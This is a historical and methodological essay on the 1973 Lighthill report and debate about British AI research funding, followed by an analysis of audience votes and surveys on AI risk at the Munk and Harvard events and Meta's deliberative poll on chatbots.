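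Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has *n* choices at every step and looks *r* steps ahead must consider *n*ʳ paths. With 10 choices at each step, that makes 100,000 paths for 5 steps and 10 billion for 10. A computer must be ten times as fast to look one step further in the same time, so faster machines alone are little help with large problems.

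Programmers therefore relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first, which isn't always the best route but usually gets you there. Lighthill pointed out that people had to supply such rules from their own detailed knowledge of a subject. The best chess programs played like an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written their rules for judging a position. He concluded that programs could succeed in a narrow area if they contained enough human knowledge, but that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

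The strongest counterexample was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which could discuss a simulated table of toy blocks in ordinary English. Lighthill admired it but noted that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to make the method unworkable for a wider range of subjects.

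Some of Lighthill's other arguments were much weaker. He suggested, while calling the idea highly uncertain, that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. He also criticized the field for its most extravagant forecasts, including claims in letters he received in 1972 that machines could be more intelligent than humans by 2000. Those forecasts were a good reason to distrust the people who made them, but they didn't show that the research was bad.

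Lighthill left costed recommendations to the council and didn't recommend a particular cut himself. The published version of his report omitted everything he had written about individual British groups. He predicted that category B would lose prestige over the next 25 years and then funding, while the other two categories moved closer to the fields that used them.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the published replies. He said that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding general principles of intelligent behaviour in machines or animals, and that it was therefore unfair to judge it only by what it contributed to automation and brain research. He thought it had done well even on that test, because its researchers had produced most of the new ideas and programming languages used in the other two areas.

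John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, made a similar objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in 1974. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems. He argued that chess, for example, requires some looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

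Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and nobody would call "building wind tunnels" the link between aircraft design and the study of bird flight. Michie saw robots as equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still primitive. Yet Lighthill's division of the field resembled one Michie had drawn for the council in the 1960s, a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his version on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

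None of Lighthill's critics denied the combinatorial explosion. Sutherland and McCarthy both said that AI researchers had known about it for years and that much of their work was finding ways around it. If a program needed human knowledge to choose what to search, how to put that knowledge into a form it could use was a scientific question. McCarthy gave an example from chess. Lighthill, like the first chess programmers, had assumed that the important knowledge lay in how a program judged positions. Experiments showed that programs usually lost because they never examined the right move. The mistake had seemed plausible to everyone until somebody tested it, which is a good argument for experimenting.

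McCarthy was also persuasive about automatic landing, which Lighthill had praised as a success for conventional engineering. He argued that those systems worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a runway that was certain to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI. But he admitted that AI techniques were not nearly ready for such problems, which was close to what Lighthill had said.

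Other replies were closer to Lighthill's view. Needham broadly agreed with him and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. He didn't want the council to reject everything with that label or to give such work privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of Michie's colleagues at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value was in explaining human thought. Bushell places him "firmly on Lighthill's side", but Longuet-Higgins also sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic research and thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software.

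Much of the dispute was about what makes research worth paying for. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Someone with that belief would see little value in category B research, even if it was done well. Sutherland thought understanding intelligence was worthwhile whether or not it had a use, so more evidence about chess programs would not have settled their disagreement.

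Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, and within that limit he was largely right, since nobody had built a program with general human abilities by then. Today's general-purpose systems came at least two decades later, and they rely on neural networks, which descend partly from models of the brain. Lighthill had put such models in category C, which he thought worth supporting. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) mentions an early neural network at Edinburgh in 1969 and a doctoral thesis on vision by Geoffrey Hinton. Longuet-Higgins supervised Hinton, who later became a pioneer of neural networks. So a funder who followed Lighthill's advice exactly could still have paid for some of the work that led to modern AI.

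### The debate at the Royal Institution

The debate took place at the Royal Institution, a scientific society in London known for its public lectures. The recording's page on the University of Edinburgh AIAI site, *BBC TV* (2017), dates the debate to June 1973, about eleven months after Lighthill finished his review. The BBC made the programme for *Controversy*, a series that ran from 1971 to 1975. According to Cole (2017), one speaker would present a contentious thesis to a panel of opponents and an audience, who could then question the speaker.

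The title of the programme listing states the thesis, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. This is narrower than Cole's summary, that AI research as a whole was a dead end, and it is separate from whether the council should pay for the research. Someone could have agreed that general-purpose robots were a long way off and still wanted the council to fund work towards them, or could have thought such robots possible but too expensive for Britain.

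Lighthill argued for the thesis, and Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory argued against it. Gregory, a psychologist, had helped to found the Edinburgh department with Michie before moving to Bristol. The chemist George Porter chaired the debate. No one on the panel was there to support Lighthill, although Needham's published reply shows that other scientists agreed with him. The three-to-one split was therefore a poor guide to how expert opinion was divided.

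In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple case that is convenient for experiments, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He also asked whether the public had any legitimate complaints about how AI researchers had spent its money, and answered that too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something new and didn't design experiments that would contribute to a theory. The notes don't show how much of this he said in the debate.

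The broadcast was a shortened version of the debate. In a letter to the producer, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair and the result representative of what people had said, and he thought the cuts had mostly improved it. This is fairly strong evidence that the editing was fair, since McCarthy had argued against Lighthill and had watched the tapes to see how his own arguments had been edited.

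McCarthy's one complaint was that the BBC had cut a remark by Lighthill but kept McCarthy's reply to it. Lighthill had said during the debate that his own subject, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had replied with a dig about not identifying AI with his own career. McCarthy thought the remark could have helped scientists who knew more about physics than about AI to judge Lighthill's pessimism, because they would have known how far to trust him about hydrodynamics.

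The audience was invited, and the programme makers evidently valued questions from people with relevant expertise and weren't trying to assemble a cross-section of the public. In an August 1972 episode of the series, on whether evolution explains the roles of men and women, members of a women's liberation group dominated the questions, heckled the speakers and walked out before the end. The producer defended showing the protest but thought it unfortunate that nobody else had contributed when "more qualified people" were present, including anthropologists and zoologists.

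Neither the programme listing nor Cole's account of the format mentions a vote. A vote would have shown how many guests agreed with Lighthill, but not whether he had persuaded any of them, unless they had also voted before the debate.

### Did funding collapse?

Alan Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, recalls in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Lighthill's report led to drastic cuts in AI funding in Britain and across the world, a period now called the "AI winter". Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly". Howe describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, which lasted for a decade.

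A large grant from the council had paid for the Edinburgh department when it opened in 1966. Bundy, Bushell, Howe, and Williams and colleagues all describe a decline after 1973. Their agreement is good evidence that those years were hard, but weak evidence of how much money was lost. Showing that funding collapsed would require comparing the council's yearly spending on AI before and after the report, and preferably its spending on the rest of computing too, in case everyone's grants were shrinking. None of these sources gives those figures.

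Staff numbers are a rough measure of the decline in AI research at Edinburgh. Williams and colleagues call the years after the report a "lean time" and say that by 1979 the university's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff. But that figure exaggerates the decline because it doesn't include four researchers who were working elsewhere. Michie had been in a separate unit at Edinburgh since 1974, when Longuet-Higgins left to continue his research at Sussex. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979.

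The quarrels at Edinburgh would probably have caused some upheaval even without the Lighthill report. Gregory resigned in 1970, before the council had commissioned the report, and the university then reorganised the department into a school with a steering committee. When the disputes continued, the university set up its own inquiry, which in 1974 recommended keeping AI research but replacing the school with a single department and giving Michie his own unit. The Lighthill report may have made these changes harder to resist.

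In a November 1982 letter that Agar found in Lighthill's papers, Lighthill told the council's chairman, John Kingman, that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because it allowed the university to reorganise and sideline Michie. Lighthill was defending his own record, so his word isn't enough to establish this, and a department with four academic staff was hardly flourishing.

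The research continued, however. Williams and colleagues date Freddy II, a robot that could assemble toys from a heap of parts, to between 1973 and 1976, so even robotics research went on for a few years after the report. Edinburgh researchers also wrote a widely used compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) for the programming language Prolog. It was for the DECsystem-10, the American computer that Sutherland and Michie had asked for in their replies to Lighthill, so the researchers must have got access to one, although the council had been anxious about the cost.

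Bundy's claim about the rest of the world is harder to support. Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the size of Britain's, and much of its money came from the military. Howe thinks the report also damaged confidence in the United States, though less than in Britain. American funders may have read the report and agreed with it, but showing that it changed their spending would require evidence of what they decided and why.

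The report probably reduced British funding for basic AI research. Any committee that wanted to refuse a grant could now cite a distinguished scientist, and several people who knew Edinburgh describe a loss of confidence afterwards. The size of the reduction is much less certain, as is how much of it would have happened without Lighthill.

There is hardly any evidence that the debate itself had an effect. The council received the report in the summer of 1972, and American researchers protested to Flowers before the reported date of the debate. Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute, and ten others wrote on 16 May 1973, and a colleague of Nilsson's wrote on 1 June. Bushell, Howe, and Williams and colleagues all describe the damage to British AI without mentioning the broadcast. The broadcast may have spread Lighthill's doubts to academics who never read his report, but it may equally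 have increased support for the field, since three of the four speakers defended AI.

### The return of public money

The next attempt at a major British programme came in September 1982, when the council held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that apply stored expert knowledge to practical problems. The plans from that meeting became part of the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for advanced information technology that began in 1983. Edinburgh's AI department quickly grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

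Two developments had changed the government's view of AI and led it to restore funding. Companies had begun to find uses for programs that imitated an expert's decisions, and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new type of computer. Alvey was Britain's response to the Japanese project. According to Howe, Edinburgh's version of Prolog, developed when British AI had little funding, had strongly influenced that project.

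The recovery didn't prove Lighthill wrong. Alvey funded joint projects between companies and universities, which gave research much the sort of close connection with practical problems that he had recommended. The new programs also relied on large amounts of human knowledge about narrow subjects, as he had said successful programs must. Robotics grew at Edinburgh, but its projects included industrial assembly and unmanned vehicles, which he would have counted as automation.

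Needham had agreed with Lighthill, but he later helped British AI research recover. In October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on the field and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Supporting a particular group was consistent with his advice to the council in 1973, when he warned against judging everything called AI as a single block.

### What the council could learn from the argument

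Lighthill wanted the council to hear opposing views before it decided. He observed that scientists with military or similar funding often avoided disagreeing in public, hoping to protect total funding for science. He thought a poorer country like Britain couldn't afford this.

The published replies let the council see which of Lighthill's claims had survived criticism. They also contained admissions that a questionnaire might have missed. Sutherland disagreed with Lighthill about the value of basic research, but he thought that most of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He warned that spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away would bring no benefit, because Britain had so few first-class researchers. He wanted money for promising individuals over five to seven years, training in America and a suitable computer. McCarthy thought that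 Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but in the same review he called the field only moderately successful.

The contributors signed their claims, so readers could take their interests into account. Michie, who had founded the oldest British group, rejected Sutherland's low opinion of British research but acknowledged that he wasn't the right person to answer it. He referred readers to Nilsson's assessment of his unit instead. Sutherland worked at Sussex, which also wanted an American computer. McCarthy made his optimism checkable by writing that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs hadn't improved enough by 1978, and he lost it.

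The exchange was less useful for deciding which grants to award. The published report left out Lighthill's comments on British groups, so his critics couldn't answer them publicly. Nobody compared the likely benefits of AI research with those of other research the council could have funded with the same money. The categories were also too vague for dividing up funds. Michie put computer chess in category B, as Lighthill had, while McCarthy thought Lighthill had put it in category A, which Lighthill approved of. A committee would have had trouble sorting applications into categories that two leading researchers understood differently.

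The council also couldn't have learned how common any of these views were, because only a handful of prominent people wrote replies or sat on the television panel, and several of them had worked together and fallen out. A survey of everyone working in British computing and psychology would have shown whether Sutherland or Needham was closer to the majority, but not who was right.

The public, whose taxes paid for the research, had no formal part in the argument. Organisers of more recent debates have polled their audiences, and British funders now hold workshops to ask members of the public about research. In the early 1970s, viewers who wanted a say had to write a letter. Many wrote to the BBC, the Royal Institution and the newspapers after the 1972 programme, and Cole reports that the letters were all directed at the women's liberation protesters. Like the raw answers to an opt-in poll,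 these letters are a poor measure of public opinion.

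## Debates with audience votes: Toronto in 2023 and Harvard in 2026

Since the television debate of 1973, organisers of some debates on AI have asked the audience to vote on the same question before and after hearing the speakers. They usually treat the change in the result, known as the swing, as a measure of persuasion. But a swing can also appear because some people vote only once, vote tactically or misread the question.

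### The Munk Debate on AI

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a long-running public debate series based in Toronto, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at the city's Roy Thomson Hall. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on machine learning, according to the technology blog Global Nerdy.

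The two opponents of the motion also disagreed with each other. LeCun accepted that machines could become more intelligent than people but expected engineers to keep them under control. Mitchell thought such machines were a long way off and that talk of extinction distracted people from the harms AI already causes. Audience members could therefore have voted against the motion because they thought superhuman AI would be safe or because they thought nobody would build it soon.

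The motion also didn't specify how large a risk has to be to count as a threat, so someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could honestly have voted either way.

In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said the debate might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a 3-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. About 64% of those who voted at the end still thought AI posed an existential threat.

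LeCun and Mitchell won with 36% of the vote because the organisers judge a debate by how far the vote shifts. This is reasonable for a contest, since ticket buyers may favour one side from the start, and counting only the final votes would reward the speakers with the more popular opinion. But winning under this rule doesn't show that most of the audience agreed with the winners.

The rule also puts the more popular side at a disadvantage, because it has more supporters to lose. For example, if 670 of 1,000 voters support the motion and two equally persuasive teams each win over 9% of the other side's supporters, about 60 people switch to opposing the motion and 30 switch to supporting it. Support falls from 67% to 64%, and the opponents win.

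In that example about 90 people changed their minds, three times as many as the swing suggests. Munk Debates (2023) made this mistake when it summarised a newspaper article about the event, writing that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The 3 points are a net figure, and the number who changed their minds could have been much larger, or even zero.

### Trouble with the closing vote

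It could have been zero because the electronic voting system apparently failed at the end of the debate. One audience member reported that the voting page wouldn't load. The organisers then asked people to vote by email, and they haven't published how many did. Early accounts gave different closing figures, one as low as 61%. In 2018 the organisers had also announced the wrong result for a debate on populism, which they corrected the next day, blaming a technical error.

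If the people who voted at the end were different from those who voted at the start, the result could have changed without anyone changing their mind. Suppose again that 670 out of 1,000 people support the motion at first. If 90 supporters don't vote again and everyone else votes as before, support falls from 67% to 64% (580 out of 910).

A small difference in drop-out between supporters and opponents is enough to produce this swing. If 50% of the opponents and 44% of the supporters reply to the email, support also falls to 64%. The table lists several events that could produce the same swing.

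| After an opening vote of 670 to 330 | For | Against | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 supporters don't vote again | 580 | 330 | 64 |
| 50% of opponents and 44% of supporters vote again | 295 | 165 | 64 |
| 60 supporters and 30 opponents switch sides | 640 | 360 | 64 |
| 30 supporters switch and no opponents do | 640 | 360 | 64 |
| 30 opponents pretended to be supporters in the opening vote | 640 | 360 | 64 |

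The organisers would have to link each person's two votes and count the people who voted only once to separate these possibilities. The published result doesn't separate them, so it is very weak evidence that the debate made anyone less worried about AI. It is better evidence that LeCun and Mitchell didn't persuade a large part of the audience, though even that depends on who answered the email.

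### Tactical and confused voters

The last row of the table describes tactical voting. When the swing decides the winner, people can help their own side by voting against it in the first vote. There is no evidence that anyone did this in Toronto, but some people suspected it at an earlier debate on AI.

In 2016 the American series Intelligence Squared held a debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports that at the start 30% supported the motion, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. People watching online could also vote. The side arguing for distrust won with an unusually large swing.

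An audience member who wrote about the debate for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, suggested that some people might have voted tactically. The writer also remembered people being confused by the motion. Because it began with "Don't", anyone who distrusted AI had to vote for the motion, and some may have voted the wrong way at first and corrected themselves later. The writer thought the losing side had better arguments, so had a motive to look for other explanations for the result. But the wording was a problem, and the organisers could have avoided it by dropping the "Don't".

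In 2018, the University of Bath ended a series of events on the ethics of machine learning with a public debate. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, says the audience voted anonymously with electronic clickers before and after the debate. People couldn't see any results until the voting had closed, so they couldn't follow the majority, as they can in a show of hands.

Bryson noticed that the audience was largely optimistic about technology, at least before the debate, and attributed this to who attends AI events in Bath. In Toronto, two thirds of the audience voted before the debate that AI was an existential threat. The two audiences were asked different questions, but an audience's opening vote depends a lot on who decides to come.

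More people in Bath thought that AI was incompatible with democracy than thought it was bad for society. This is strange unless some of them didn't value democracy much or interpreted the questions differently. Bryson reconstructed the wording from memory, so the difference may not mean much.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on that danger. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, asked questions for about 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

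In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of their own event by surveying the audience at the start and end. Soares had an obvious interest in finding that people agreed with him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses, and they published enough detail for readers to check the main calculation.

Kestin and Soares took their main question, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. They told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

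About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 could be matched across both. Kestin and Soares compared the first and second answers of those 89, which avoided the main problem with the Toronto vote, that people could enter or leave the group between votes.

Drop-out can still make the event look more persuasive than it was. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. The average estimate rose by 6.4 points among the 89 people who answered both surveys. If the other 40 had also answered the second survey and kept their estimates the same, the average rise would have been 4.4 points.

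### What changed at Harvard

The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each band, but that exaggerates the typical change, because most people (54 of the 89) chose the same band both times. The average, which is more informative here, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The 40–60% band was also labelled "roughly a coin flip". Some people may choose the middle band when they don't know, as they may when asked for a percentage. Before the talk, only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimate, compared with 28% afterwards. Some people who moved from the middle band to a higher one may have gone from having no opinion to having one.

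The change was largest among people who knew least about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up (%) | Stayed the same (%) | Went down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The groups started with similar estimates, so the pattern didn't arise because the more knowledgeable people had less room to raise theirs. The simplest explanation is that they had already heard most of Soares's arguments.

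Another explanation is possible because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might conclude that they hadn't known much before, while someone who hadn't might feel they had already heard it all. Asking at the start would have ruled this out.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human goals. But only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any explanation.

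### A likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1

Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this result. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same data would be under two hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that a change was as likely to be upward as downward. The probability of getting these 35 changes in any particular order would then be (1/2)³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion. The other is that each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, which is the proportion they observed. The probability would then be (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, or about 1 in 9.2 million. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

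(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

Kestin and Soares took the figure of 29 in 35 from the data, which makes the ratio as large as it can be. If they had treated every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand, the ratio would have been about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that upward changes outnumbered downward ones for some reason other than luck.

The calculation uses only the direction of each change, so it can't show why people changed their answers. A person who ticked a higher band to be polite to the speaker counts the same as a person who found the argument convincing. If politeness had caused all 29 upward changes, the ratio would still be 3,734 to 1.

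Some people may have answered out of politeness. They had spent an hour listening to someone argue that AI could kill everyone before they saw the same questions again, so they could easily guess which answer Soares hoped for. The survey's anonymity should have reduced the pressure to give that answer, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it couldn't remove it.

The ratio, however large, also doesn't measure the views of people who weren't there. The 89 had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 73 of them were already at least moderately familiar with its arguments. Their median estimate before the talk was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The instruction to assume that nobody would impede AI companies probably raised the Harvard estimates too, but much of the gap must come from who attended.

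There was also no opposing speaker. Kestin raised objections, some collected from colleagues beforehand, so the event was more balanced than an ordinary book talk. But an interviewer usually moves on after the guest answers an objection, while a committed opponent would have replied to the answer. When LeCun and Mitchell had equal time in Toronto, support for the motion didn't rise. The two events differed in too many other ways to show that having opponents was the reason, but this would be easy to test by randomly assigning people to hear Soares alone or with a critic.

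It is also unclear how long the effect lasted, because the second survey came immediately after the event. In the experiment on AI and jobs, the effects of reading a politician's statement were no longer detectable after two months. An hour with an author may leave a stronger impression than a short text, but only a later survey could show this.

### Polls on the extinction-risk statement

Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a sentence that had already appeared in several polls. The statement, published in May 2023 and signed by hundreds of AI researchers and public figures, says reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. At Harvard, 93% agreed before the event and 96% afterwards.

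Among 89 people, the difference between 93% and 96% is about two people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares compare the 96% with two earlier results. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with the sentence (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*). *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of 273 students agreed in April 2024.

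The people at the event had little in common with the students surveyed, so comparing the two groups may wrongly suggest that opinion at Harvard changed dramatically in two years. Only 4 of the 89 people at the event were undergraduates, and about half worked outside universities. The student survey went to every undergraduate and covered study habits and careers as well as AI risk, so it was less likely than the event to attract people because they feared extinction.

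Harvard's AI Safety Student Team helped to run the student survey. Its involvement would presumably have raised agreement if it had any effect, but agreement was far below the national figure. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than those who hadn't. When asked to describe their biggest concerns in their own words, students gave 134 answers, of which 9 were about extinction and 44 were about lost jobs. Many students therefore agreed that preventing extinction should be a priority but didn't bring it up themselves.

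Other polls also found less agreement than the AI Policy Institute did. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% would agree. In a British survey described in *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023), 48% agreed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government published before its 2023 AI safety summit, found agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

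| Survey | Who answered | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 American adults | 59 | 26 |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | 70 | – |
| Dupont, October 2023 | British public | 48 | 12 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, October 2023 | Adults in nine countries, about 1,100 in each | 40–56 | 13 or less |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues, April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40 | – |
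| Kestin and Soares, March 2026, before the event | 89 people at a book talk | 93 | – |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026, after the event | The same 89 people | 96 | – |

The two American polls from the summer of 2023 differ by 11 points, even though they used the same sentence. One sampled voters and the other estimated the views of all adults, and they recruited people from different online panels. The international survey may have used a slightly different sentence. The British government quotes it without the words "from AI", which would make it easier for people worried about other causes of extinction to agree.

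The sentence is easy to agree with. The Center for AI Safety wanted a short statement that people with different views could sign, and the sentence mentions no cost, policy or probability. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely can still want governments to guard against it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities warns that people who agree with the sentence may not support specific policies that would make AI risk a priority comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

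Opinion also changed between these polls and the Harvard event, at least among some Americans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Being concerned is different from wanting a global priority, so this figure isn't an update of the 70%. But changes in opinion over time may explain part of the gap between the 2026 audience and the older polls, especially if the audience was mostly liberal.

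### What would make an audience vote useful to a funder?

The votes in Toronto, Bath and Harvard don't appear to have influenced any funding decision. The accounts of these events don't mention a funder waiting for the result, and none of the published questions was about public money. The 1973 debate, by contrast, was about a review that a funder had commissioned.

It is hard to see how a funder could have used the results. A person who voted for the motion in Toronto might have wanted more research on AI safety, less AI research of every kind, or stricter laws with no change in research budgets. Someone who agreed with LeCun that engineers would keep AI under control might still have supported funding for research on how to do so. At Harvard, people who agreed with the title of Soares's book could reasonably have preferred a ban to a grant programme.

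A more useful debate would have the audience vote on a funding decision in which choosing one option means giving up the other. A funder with £20 million to spend could ask whether the money should go to research on controlling advanced AI or to research on using AI in medicine. The speakers for each option would approve the wording of the question, as the two sides did in the joint poll on California's AI safety bill.

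The audience should come from a random sample of the public rather than from ticket sales. The funder would probably have to pay people to attend, since otherwise those who accepted would be the ones most interested in AI. The funder should also choose some of the sample at random to vote twice without hearing the debate. If their answers changed as much as the audience's, the news or the repeated question would be the cause, not the speakers.

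Each person would need an anonymous code so that the funder could link their votes. The funder could then publish how many people switched in each direction, how many stayed with each option and how many voted only once. Voting should be secret, as it was in Bath. The funder should look at final support instead of rewarding the larger swing, to remove the incentive to fake the opening vote. A third vote a few months later would show whether people still held the same opinion.

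Such an event would have to be larger than the one at Harvard. If 12.5% of the audience switched sides in one direction and 7.5% in the other, the funder would need about 620 people to vote twice, in addition to the people who don't hear the debate, for a good chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. If it wanted a considered opinion on research spending, it would also have to give the audience more than an hour, as organisers of deliberative polls do.

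## Surveys that inform people before asking them

Deliberative polls ask people the same questions before and after they consider the arguments, and give them much more time to do so than the Harvard audience had. In a policy simulation, each respondent instead works alone through a briefing and a series of opposing arguments before giving an opinion. A research funder could use either design to ask about spending, although the best-known examples on AI were about how companies should behave.

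### A weekend of discussion about chatbots

In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. It called the event a Community Forum and ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research and consulting organisation. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results.

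YouGov first interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer both surveys without attending. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey.

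Participants received briefing material, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Over one weekend they met by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't spoken, intervening when someone was rude and moving each group through the agenda. Near the end of a discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, many of them supplied by the advisory committee. Everyone then gathered online to hear the answers. After the weekend, participants and the control group answered the survey again.

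Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and describe the results as generalisable to each country's population. That is doubtful, because fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed took part. Before the event, 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew found that about a third of American adults had used a chatbot in 2024. The forum evidently attracted people who were already interested in the technology.

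### How much the discussions changed opinion

The largest shifts in any country were about 16 percentage points. Among Americans, opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. In Spain, support for making chatbots human-like rose from 37.7% to 53.7%.

Some of the shifts came from people who previously had no opinion. For example, the share of Americans who supported preventing chatbots with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role rose by 15.6 points, while the share who answered "don't know" fell by 10.6 points.

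The control group shows how much opinion might have changed without the event. Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change, a method called difference in differences. The table shows this calculation for the proposal about using past conversations without telling the user, which people rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
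|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Brazil's difference of 1.15 points was the largest in the study. In the United States, more than a third of the participants' change also appeared in the control group, which had only answered a questionnaire. A before-and-after comparison, like the one at Harvard, would have counted the whole change as an effect of the discussions. In Germany, about half of the change appeared in the control group, and the rest could be due to chance.

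Of the 144 differences measured across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. The weekend therefore changed some opinions, but it had no detectable effect on most proposals. Chang and colleagues rightly treat the unchanged opinions as results too, since people kept them after hearing the other side.

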